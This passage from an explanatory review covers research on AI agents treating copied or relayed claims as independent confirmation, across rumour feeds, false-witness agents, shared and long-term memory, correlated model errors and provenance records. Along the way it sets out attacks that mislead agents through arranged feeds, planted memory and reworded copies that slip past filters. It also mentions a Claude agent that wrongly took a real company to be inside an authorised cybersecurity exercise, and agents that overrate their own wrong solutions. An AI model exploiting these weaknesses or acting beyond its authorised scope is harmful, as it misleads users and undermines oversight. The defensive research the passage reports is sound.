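Combining answers didn't solve the problem. A majority vote across five runs of a model accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that saw the original feed and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. All five runs had read the same feed, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. Voting also works poorly when most voters are usually wrong, as they were here.

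These rates describe a deliberate attack. On one event, the full procedure for selecting and revising posts achieved 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt. An ordinary feed, which nobody has arranged to mislead, should do less damage. The judge was a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, so a stronger one might do better. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so the experiment measures unsupported conclusions, not necessarily wrong ones.

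Hu and colleagues also tested a remedy, a monitor that checks whether any single post is enough to establish the claim. If none is and the feed strongly promotes the claim, the monitor warns the agent, which may answer "uncertain". The monitor improved the accuracy of four models by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers replaced the real names and wrote new feeds.

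Much of that gain may come from general caution. Rumours made up 158 of the 238 test claims, and "uncertain" counted as a correct response to a rumour, so a model that accepted no claims would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the models scored 68% to 77% with fictional names and lower with real ones. The monitor found a post with direct support in only 39% of the feeds about claims that were not rumours, so it would warn agents about many sound conclusions.

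### Messages and summaries

When agents exchange messages over several rounds, a claim can seem better supported because it comes back to the agent that made it. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this persuasion bias. In their model, people repeatedly average their own opinion with those they hear, without adjusting for repetition. Someone whose opinion reaches others through many paths gains influence, whether or not they know more.

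For example, suppose a coordinator and nine worker agents each start with an equally good estimate of how much lead a kettle seal releases. In every round, the coordinator averages all ten estimates, and each worker averages its own with the coordinator's. The workers' estimates soon include part of the coordinator's first estimate, which the coordinator then counts again. By the time all ten agree, the coordinator's first estimate makes up 10/28 of the result, or 36%, and each worker's makes up 7%. A plain average would have given each estimate 10%. The extra weight makes the error variance of the result about 1.7 times that of a plain average.

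Language models don't average so mechanically, but a claim can still spread far through their messages. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five agents 120 stories in which characters move an object between containers. Each agent saw some of the moves, and together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. The researchers compared honest teams with teams in which one of the two agents that had seen the last move gave false testimony.

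The experiment tested three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. In honest teams, a majority found the right location in 72.5% of runs. With one false witness, this fell to 14.17%, even though the count excluded the false witness's own vote. About half of the failures were majorities for the wrong location, and the rest ended without an agreed answer. The false account was also relayed more times than the true one. By the third round of discussion, agents that held only the false account had received it through an average of 2.66 steps, compared with 1.33 for agents that held only the true account, counting a direct reference to the testimony as one step.

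False testimony can mislead a group even after the witness leaves. In a test with GPT-5.5, the witness gave its false testimony and left before the discussion. The remaining four agents found the right location in about 31% of runs, compared with 77.5% when the witness left without saying anything useful. Honest agents kept passing the claim on. In the last round, 273 honest agents across the 120 stories still referred to the false testimony, and 197 of them accepted the location it supported.

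Some of the agents' trust was reasonable. In a third of the stories, the false witness described an extra move after the real last one. An honest account of the real move doesn't contradict that claim, so a careful person might have believed it too. The experiment is better evidence that a false claim persists after its source leaves than that agents reason badly about it.

#### Conflicts that disappear before the final report

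A summary can also hide a disagreement by leaving out one side. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. For example, a company's revenue might differ between files. Agents had to write a report on problems in the documents without knowing about the conflicts.

In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In another, a lead agent could choose whether to create workers. In the most restrictive one, workers had to read separate sets of documents, and the lead could see only what they reported. The table combines the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

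| Share of planted conflicts | Single agent | Optional workers | Required workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents retrieved both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The lead or single agent had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The report correctly flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When workers were required, they found the most conflicting evidence, but the resulting reports flagged the fewest conflicts. Most of the loss happened when workers reported to the lead, where they passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the conflicting pairs they had found. A worker that saw only one set of files had no reason to mention an ordinary revenue figure. This left the lead with a small data void, since it received one figure but not the one that contradicted it.

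When both figures reached the lead, it flagged 72.2% of conflicts if one contributor had sent both figures and 17.1% if different contributors had sent them. These percentages don't isolate the effect of splitting, because the cases may have differed in difficulty and the restrictive arrangement changed several things at once. Still, the arrangement with optional workers did best for all three models, which suggests letting the lead open the sources itself and allowing workers' reading to overlap.

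### Stored memory

A single agent can turn one claim into several apparent sources by writing notes about its own notes. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines Memory Echo as the extra prominence an old claim gains this way without new evidence. The original claim may once have been true. For example, a kettle may have been a good recommendation last year, before the maker changed the seal.

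The researchers stored an old claim in four memory systems and tested 190 questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent stored the claim once. In the second, it also retrieved the claim six times. In the third, it wrote a new version of the claim into memory after each retrieval. The agent then received the same verified correction in all three conditions.

To measure the echo, the researchers calculated how much of the retrieved list came from the old claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher places count for more, with weights of 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Before the correction, the score was about 0.39 whether the agent had stored the claim once or also retrieved it, and 0.93 with rewriting.

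Rewriting also made the answers less accurate. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy after the correction was 98.4% in the conditions without rewriting and between 64% and 68% in those with it. Agents gave the old answer in about a fifth of the cases with rewriting, and never without it. After 30 further searches with no new writing, the old claim was still nearly as prominent as before them. The experiment forced a rewrite after every retrieval, so it doesn't show how often real agents rewrite what they retrieve.

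Li and colleagues propose a remedy that allows only one record from each group with the same source, excludes records that a verified correction has replaced, and tells the model to prefer the verified evidence. A final check can replace the draft answer with a short passage from that evidence. Accuracy, averaged over conditions with and without rewriting, rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6.

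Discounting copies was only part of the remedy. With DeepSeek, the first two parts together reached 63.7% accuracy, and adding the verified evidence raised it to 91.2%. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. It also relied on source labels that the researchers supplied, which an ordinary agent may not have.

Agents that grade their own work can create a related loop. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that overrate wrong solutions in their memory and then reuse them as trusted examples. The most overrated errors can have the most influence on later decisions, even when each is stored only once.

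#### Deciding what enters a shared memory

When agents share a memory, one agent's mistake becomes available to the whole team. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rules for which claims to let into the memory. Teams of six agents worked on invented scenarios for six rounds. Another agent then answered a question using only the shared memory. The teams ran on Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B or Claude Opus 5.

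When the memory held one false claim and no competing true one, the answering agent endorsed the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The agent had no other source and no way to check the claim. When the memory also held a true claim, the agent gave the false answer alone in 15% of cases, though it often mentioned both. With three or more false claims and a true one, that share rose to 42%.

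In one set of scenarios, an agent received a false report and a copy of it. The table shows how often the answering agent later adopted the false claim under different rules, averaged over the models.

| Rule for admitting a claim | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote over cited sources | 88% | 85% | 78% |
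| Decision by a judge model | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Two sources after removing similar texts | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Official source required | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Researchers' own record of who copied whom | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing similar texts stopped exact copies, but not most reworded ones. Requiring an official source stopped copies unless they carried an official label. Only a rule that used the true record of copying, which ordinary rules don't have, stopped all three kinds of copy. Even that rule couldn't establish whether a claim was true. When two independent reports made the same false claim, it admitted the claim 95% of the time.

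Across all scenarios, strict rules that required independent sources also kept out most true claims. They let in only 5% to 13% of true claims, compared with 12% to 31% of false ones. Requiring an official source gave the best balance, with false answers in 6% to 9% of cases, largely because the scenarios usually labelled official sources correctly.

One result suggests that sharing doesn't always reinforce errors. Li and colleagues let the agents write to the shared memory but not read it. The Claude team then proposed about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false claims that entered memory only fell from 28 to 27. Reading each other's notes had led the agents to repeat existing errors rather than make new ones. But this test admitted every claim, so it can't show whether repetition would help false claims get past a rule that admits claims based on their number of supporters.

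### Votes and judges

A team could avoid many of these problems by having agents work separately and combining their answers at the end. The agents then can't copy each other, but they may still have *correlated errors*, meaning that they share mistakes more often than chance would produce. When they do, each extra answer adds less evidence than an independent answer would, as with reports that have a common origin.

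*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

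Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The two best models available may therefore catch fewer of each other's errors than two slightly worse models that are less alike.

Random choice is a low baseline, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and people who have never met might choose the same one. Two models can likewise make the same mistake without having learned it from the same page. The cause makes little difference to a vote, though, because models that share a mistake will vote for the same wrong answer either way.

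Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated and they pick wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, that figure falls only to 96%. But models may also tend to fail on the same questions. If both are wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and the 60% rate still holds, an answer they agree on is right 91% of the time. We therefore can't work out how much a second model helps from the 60% rate alone.

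*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of how shared errors can affect a vote among models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%. A vote may still be sensible when nobody knows in advance which model is best, but here it missed many answers that a minority had right.

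Correlated errors also make judge models less reliable. In tests by Kim and colleagues, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also underrated more accurate models.

### When discussion corrects an error

Agents can also correct one another. Yan and colleagues found that three rounds of discussion in honest teams raised the share of correct majorities by 10.8 percentage points, beyond the gain from reading the first testimonies. With a false witness, discussion mainly turned uncertainty into agreement on the wrong location.

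In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested when debate is better than a simple vote. They gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a group, none of which intended to deceive the others. They compared each debate with a vote among three agents that had read the same passages but did not communicate. They used Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

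When only one agent had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse when the debate also ended with a vote. The two agents that hadn't read the passage could outvote the one that had, but in a debate that agent sometimes persuaded them. If debate looks robust in this situation, it may only be because enough of the voters were unaffected.

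When most of the agents were misinformed, debate recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy compared with having them vote separately, or up to 29 when the last speaker decided the answer. The benefit was less consistent for Llama-3.3. Even after debate, groups in which all three agents had read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read it.

The misinformed agents spread their answer because they disagreed with the others more often, which gave the others more occasions to switch, not because they were unusually persuasive. Other agents also adopted the false answer more often when the misinformed agent spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). Groups could reduce this influence by changing who speaks last.

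Correct information can spread in the same way. On one set of commonsense questions, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25% to 28% of the harm from giving it to all three. Giving agents different evidence therefore makes sense, provided that some of it is good and that they pass it on.

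When all three agents had the false passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points with voting and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. The warning caused no statistically clear drop in accuracy when the passage was true. The debates used only false passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary web pages.

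A separate verifier listed unsupported claims after the agents had given their solutions and just before the vote. This changed some answers but never improved accuracy. In the object-moving experiment, three observers who joined the discussion without evidence of their own cut wrong majorities by 90%, but they also reduced correct ones. The judge that decided which claims entered the Claude team's shared memory was no better at telling true claims from false ones. It admitted 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones.

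These reviewers lacked new information. A reviewing agent can add evidence by opening the original document or running a test. If it only rereads the team's reports, it can make the team more careful, but it has little basis for deciding which report is true.

### Laboratory teams and deployed systems

All of these measurements come from experiments with planted claims, assigned roles or artificial feeds. They show what can happen under those conditions but don't measure how often an ordinary company's agents pass on a false claim. Some parts of the experiments were closer to real use. Zhang and colleagues ran their document reviews with the agent software that OpenAI and Anthropic provide to developers, and the memory experiments included Mem0, an existing memory system that combines duplicate records. When every claim was admitted to the shared memory, Mem0 removed many repeated entries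 but did little to reduce false answers.

Hu and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic that is one step closer to deployment. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a Claude agent inferred that a real company was part of an authorised exercise because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. As in the artificial feeds, two true observations suggested a false connection. The incident doesn't show the conclusion spreading to other agents.

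In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that companies already use agents to answer customers, process documents and write software. Some agents are beginning to deal with other organisations' agents, including unknown ones on the open internet. They distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority.

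The distinction affects how a false claim can be corrected. If one company's agents have stored the kettle rumour, the company can search their memory, delete the claim and rerun the work that used it. If a supplier's agents have already copied it, the company can ask the supplier to do the same, but may be unable to make it comply. If the claim has spread to agents on the open internet, the company may not know whom to ask.

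## Ways to trace and discount copies

A company may be unable to delete a false claim once other organisations' agents have stored it, so it is better to discount copies before an agent accepts it. Developers can tell the model to count each source once, remove copies before the model sees them, attach records of where reports came from, or have the agent trace claims itself. Bara proved that no method can always identify copies from the reports alone, so each of these remedies needs outside information about how the reports are related.

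### Telling the model to count each source once

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali tested such a sentence in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In each of their puzzles, two sources gave three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right.

The researchers varied the correlation between the correctness of any two of a source's three reports from puzzle to puzzle, using values of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The three reports are copies at 1, while at 0 their errors are independent even though all three carry the same source's name. The prompt included all of these figures.

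Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, and all six reports say yes. The correct answer then depends on the correlation:

| Correlation within a source | Number of independent reports that three are worth | Correct probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 77.5% |

The researchers told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. In this example, that always gives 77.5%, which is right when the other reports are copies but much too low when they are independent.

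Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly in all 2,976 puzzles, but their answers got worse whenever the reports weren't exact copies. Without the instruction, all but three of the two models' 5,952 answers were within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct probability. The researchers scored errors by squaring the distance between the model's probability and the correct one. With independent reports, the instruction raised this score by 0.044 for both models, equivalent to being about 21 percentage points off every time.

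Claude Haiku 5.5 also followed the instruction most of the time, but without it, the model had given related reports too much weight. The instruction raised its error score by 0.030 when the reports were independent. When they were copies, the instruction lowered the score by 0.030, which removed nearly all of the error. The instruction went from harmful to helpful at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

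GPT-6 Luna improved by 0.014 on independent reports even though it mostly failed to follow the instruction. Without the instruction, it tended to repeat the starting probability and ignore the reports, and it did this less often when given the instruction. Ranking the models only by whether they followed the instruction would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

Much of the loss comes from the particular rule. A program can calculate the average error that a rule would cause, over all possible puzzles, if a model followed it exactly:

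| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all six reports as independent | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Use each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Use each source's majority answer | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

Using the earliest report discards the other two reports even when they agree on a different answer. Using the majority answer avoids that, and its worst error is smaller than that of either other rule. It is the safest of the three rules for an agent that doesn't know how closely the reports are related, at least in puzzles like these.

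The researchers also tried a softer note, in which they told the model that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may still add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note never raised the error score of any of the four models by more than 0.0002, but it didn't help much. For Haiku with copies, it lowered the error by 0.003, about a tenth of the reduction from the strict instruction.

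Opus and Sol answered almost perfectly without the instruction, which may matter more than the instruction itself. Both models also gave verbatim and reworded copies almost exactly the same weight when the prompt showed where each report came from.

In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues described the correlations in words, on a four-step scale, instead of giving the figures. Opus then matched the exact answer in 32% of puzzles and Sol in 44%, down from 100% for both with the figures. Some of that drop was inevitable, since nobody could calculate the exact answer from words, and both models still took the scale into account. The main difficulty for the strongest models is therefore finding out how reports are related, and telling them to count each source once doesn't help with that.

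### Removing copies before the model judges

If a model gives copies too much weight, software can remove them before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this remedy in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, the same study in which their judge experiments showed that copies can persuade models. They simulated a small model that kept learning from reports arriving over 30 days, while a fixed rule or another language model decided which claims the small model should learn.

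Each run contained 500 true claims and 171 false ones. Half of the true claims had a single origin, and the rest had two or three independent ones. In the main tests, each false claim had one origin and ten copies, either lightly edited or reworded.

The researchers first counted reports and accepted any claim that had at least three. This let in every copied lie, since each had eleven reports, but only a quarter of the true claims. They then used software to group the reports it identified as copies, and accepted any claim with at least two groups. This let in 57% of the copied lies and half of the true claims.

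The 57% is the chance that the software, which recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, missed at least one of ten (1 − 0.92¹⁰). A missed copy looks like a second origin, which is all the rule requires. A liar who published twenty copies would succeed 81% of the time, so publishing more copies still improves a liar's chances when the rule counts groups.

A better method was to have a language model judge each claim after reading only the earliest report from each group:

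| Judge | Copied lies accepted: all reports | Copied lies accepted: one per group | True claims accepted: all reports | True claims accepted: one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Acceptance of copied lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points. The drop was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it usually accepts a single report about an unknown person.

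None of this helped against AI rewrites, which the text-matching software misses, so the judge saw the same reports as before.

#### Comparing names and numbers

To catch reworded copies, Metales and colleagues compared the names, places, dates, amounts and quotations in two reports. A rewrite usually keeps most of these items, while a reporter who investigates separately usually finds new ones. The researchers' entity-novelty score is:

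items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later report

If the score is below 0.4, the software treats the later report as a copy.

Suppose a news item about the K2 mentions the kettle, its maker, a shop in Leeds, a date in May and 2,000 returned kettles. A rewrite keeps those five items and adds "Britain". One of its six items is new, so it scores 0.17 and the software labels it a copy. Another report names the kettle, its maker, a laboratory, a chemist, a test date and the amount of lead the chemist measured. Four of its six items are new, so it scores 0.67 and the software keeps it as a separate report.

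With real news articles, the median score was 0.21 for phi4's rewrites and 0.68 for independent reports of the same event. The test recognised 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on which of three language models wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When phi4 added invented names and numbers to its rewrites, the test still recognised about three quarters of them.

The entity test did much worse on articles by journalists. It recognised only 11 (17%) of the 63 pairs that the researchers had identified as drawing on the same source, such as a wire story or a press release. Journalists usually add names and figures, which raises the score. Text matching was better at separating these articles from independent reports, because some of them kept long passages from the source. The two methods therefore work best together.

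The score also doesn't reflect what a report says about the names in it. "The maker confirmed the recall" and "the maker denied the recall" contain the same name, so the software could discard a denial as a copy of the rumour it denies.

#### Lies in real articles

Metales and colleagues then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both kinds of software on them. The table shows the share of lies that phi4 accepted.

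| How the lie spread | All reports | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reprinted articles | 57% | 9% |
| AI rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two outlets that colluded | 62% | 61% |

The result for reprints looks better than it should because the researchers had found those reprints with the same text-matching software. The results for AI rewrites don't have that problem, but they come from 20 original articles per row and one rewriting model. The judge also read only the sentence containing the claim.

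Even so, the software did better on rewrites than the earlier calculation implies, because its misses were concentrated on a few articles. When the rewrites contained no invented details, it caught all ten for 17 of the 20 original articles. If the same share of misses had been spread randomly across the rewrites, it would have caught all ten for only about 11 originals.

Colluding outlets don't copy each other's text, so there were no copies to remove. Metales and colleagues suggest looking for other signs that outlets aren't independent, including agency credits, shared owners, publication times and shared errors.

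Shared errors are especially strong evidence of copying. Suppose an independent writer has a 1% chance of making a particular mistake. Two independent writers would both make it once in 10,000 cases, but a writer and a copyist would share it once in 100, which is 100 times as often. Agreement on a fact that 99% of writers get right is almost no evidence of copying, because two independent writers would both get it right about 98% of the time, compared with 99% for a writer and a copyist. This is why the invented "Wilhelm" in Guttenberg's name was such a clear sign of copying, but only to people who already knew it was false.

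### Records of where a report came from

If every report came with a reliable record of its sources, software could trace copies without guessing from the text. C2PA, a standard developed by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others, lets publishers attach a signed record to a file. The record can state who signed it, which tools made or edited the file, and which earlier files went into it. Agents can keep similar logs of the pages they read, the messages they receive and the text they write.

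A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or that the file's contents are true. The kettle blogger could put a valid signature on the original post. Somebody who retold the story in new words could also publish it without any record.

Bara explains that a reader can safely ignore a report if a trustworthy record proves that it used only reports the reader already has and that its writer added no knowledge of their own. But two reports may still be related even if the record shows no shared source. Separate datasets can sample the same population, separate sensors can suffer from the same interference, and two documents can share a source that nobody recorded. For example, two laboratories could test different kettles with test kits from the same faulty batch.

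A record that reports share a source also doesn't establish how much to discount them. In Shao and colleagues' puzzles, every source label was correct, but three reports from one source could be worth anything from one independent report to three.

People may have reasons not to disclose their sources. If readers give independent reports more weight, publishers gain by hiding what they copied. Others may have to protect their informants. Two newspapers might want to prove that they had different informants without naming them, and Bara leaves open how they could do this.

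Records are probably easiest to keep within one organisation's team of agents, where the software that gives each agent its documents can also log them. The remedies for agent memory described earlier rely on source labels of this kind. On the open web, a missing record is very weak evidence against a page, since most legitimate pages don't have one either.

#### Training models to use the record

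A record of where reports came from is useful only if the model takes it into account, and several experiments have found that models can identify a shared origin without using that information. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to use it. They wrote puzzles in which every report was labeled as either a new observation or a relay of an earlier report.

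In ordinary training, the models learned the correct probability for individual puzzles. Huang and colleagues' method also compared related puzzles. It penalised a model if adding only relayed reports to a puzzle changed the model's answer, or if a new observation affected the answer differently after a long series of relays than without them.

After eight relays that added no evidence, Qwen3-4B's answer shifted by an average of 1.01 in log-odds with ordinary training, enough to move a probability of 50% to 73%. With the new method, it shifted by 0.09, enough to move 50% to only 52%. Phi-4-mini improved almost as much. The two models' errors in judging how far a new observation should change their answers also fell by 41% and 44%.

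A model could resist relays by ignoring all new reports, so the researchers tested whether these models did. The same author presented the same result either as a relay or as a new measurement. The difference in the models' responses was 3% to 7% of the correct size with ordinary training and 77% to 78% with the new method.

Huang and colleagues also simulated recirculation. In each of three rounds, the model's answer returned as a report, and one to three simulated people repeated it. The number of people depended on how confident the model was and how much they trusted it. The new method reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure.

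All of this assumes the records are correct. The false note about independence had little effect in the judge experiments, but a model that has learned to rely on provenance labels may be easier to fool. The models were also small and answered only yes-or-no questions. The new method showed them 13 versions of each puzzle instead of seven, which may account for part of the improvement.

### Tracing and attributing claims

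Since most web pages have no provenance record, an agent usually has to investigate a claim's origin as a reporter would. For the kettle story, it could follow the links in each article, search for distinctive phrases and compare publication dates. If the trail ended at the blog, it could look for evidence that didn't come from the blog, such as a recall notice or a laboratory test. It could then write:

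"Five websites report that the K2's seal leaches lead. All five appear to go back to one blog post, which cites a friend of the author. I found no recall notice or laboratory test."

This answer attributes the claim, gives the number of origins and shows the owner what evidence is missing. In NPR's test, ChatGPT similarly traced figures about a Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media.

Tracing often fails because sites omit links or delete pages, and the oldest page an agent can find may itself be a copy. When this happens, the agent should say that it couldn't establish whether the reports are independent. It should write "several sources confirm it" only if it has found signs of separate investigation, such as different witnesses or tests.

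#### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. It also asked Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

That should help with an anonymous gadget site. It helps less when reputable outlets repeat an error, as German newspapers did with "Wilhelm", because each site looks reliable. An agent also has to separate its trust in the search tool from its trust in the pages, because a search engine can work perfectly and still return five copies of a rumour.

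OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency among those values, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. An agent that presents five copies as confirmation misrepresents how much it knows, so the principle seems to apply even without intent to deceive.

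The revision also adds manipulation by third parties to its list of risks, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). This would cover a propaganda network but not the kettle blogger, who wasn't trying to manipulate anyone. A new section covers memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. Newsroom America says the section is about using such context to understand what people want. That is a different problem from deciding whether a web page is right.

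These documents describe goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick reports.

#### When to abstain

According to The Decoder, OpenAI thinks an unsure model should use outside tools, ask for help or stop responding instead of guessing. Using a tool helps if it finds independent evidence, but the agent in the kettle story used a search tool and became so confident because of the copies it found.

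Letting a model abstain isn't enough either. When Metales and colleagues let phi4 answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the false claims when given one report, but for only 4% when given three copies. Because copies can make a model less likely to abstain, this option works better if software removes them first.

The more harm a mistake would do, the surer an agent should be before it endorses a claim. If wrongly endorsing a claim does nine times as much harm as rightly endorsing one does good, the agent should endorse only claims that are at least 90% likely to be true. A claim from a single original source that is right 70% of the time doesn't meet this standard, however many sites reprint it. The agent can still tell the user what the source reported.

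### The cost of too much scepticism

Rules that block lies also block true claims, especially those with a single origin. Metales and colleagues varied the share of their stream's true claims that had a single origin. When that share was a fifth, the rule that required two groups of reports accepted 80% of true claims. When it was four fifths, the rule accepted only 22%. In both cases, it also accepted more than 40% of the copied lies.

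Having a model judge one report from each group rejects far fewer true claims, but the number depends on the model. In the test with reprinted articles, using phi4 as the judge kept out about 80 more of the 171 lies, along with 12 of the 500 true claims. Llama 3.2 kept out about 85 more lies but also 52 true claims, because it had been relying on repetition to accept true claims too. Against colluding outlets, Llama lost the same true claims and kept out no additional lies, so the share of lies among the claims it accepted rose from 23% to 30%.

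Filtering looks better in this stream than it might elsewhere because about a quarter of the claims here were false. If only 10 of 1,000 claims were copied lies, then at phi4's rates the filter would keep out about 5 additional lies and 24 true claims. That could be worthwhile if the lies were dangerous and the true claims trivial, but not if the true claims included safety warnings.

The simulated learner missed true information mainly because of the judges, not because of copies. Even when the judges saw every report, the learner picked up only 17% to 38% of correct updates to facts the judges already had an answer for, compared with 98% when it learned from every report without a judge. An agent that relies too heavily on its training will miss real changes, such as a manufacturer replacing a faulty seal, however carefully it counts sources.

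Unlike a filter, which can only accept or reject a claim, an agent answering a question can report one without endorsing it. If one chemist has found lead in the K2 kettle and nobody else has tested it, the agent can tell the owner that. A later writer might drop the attribution. That risk is a good reason to leave a baseless rumour out of a published article, but the owner needs to know about the test.
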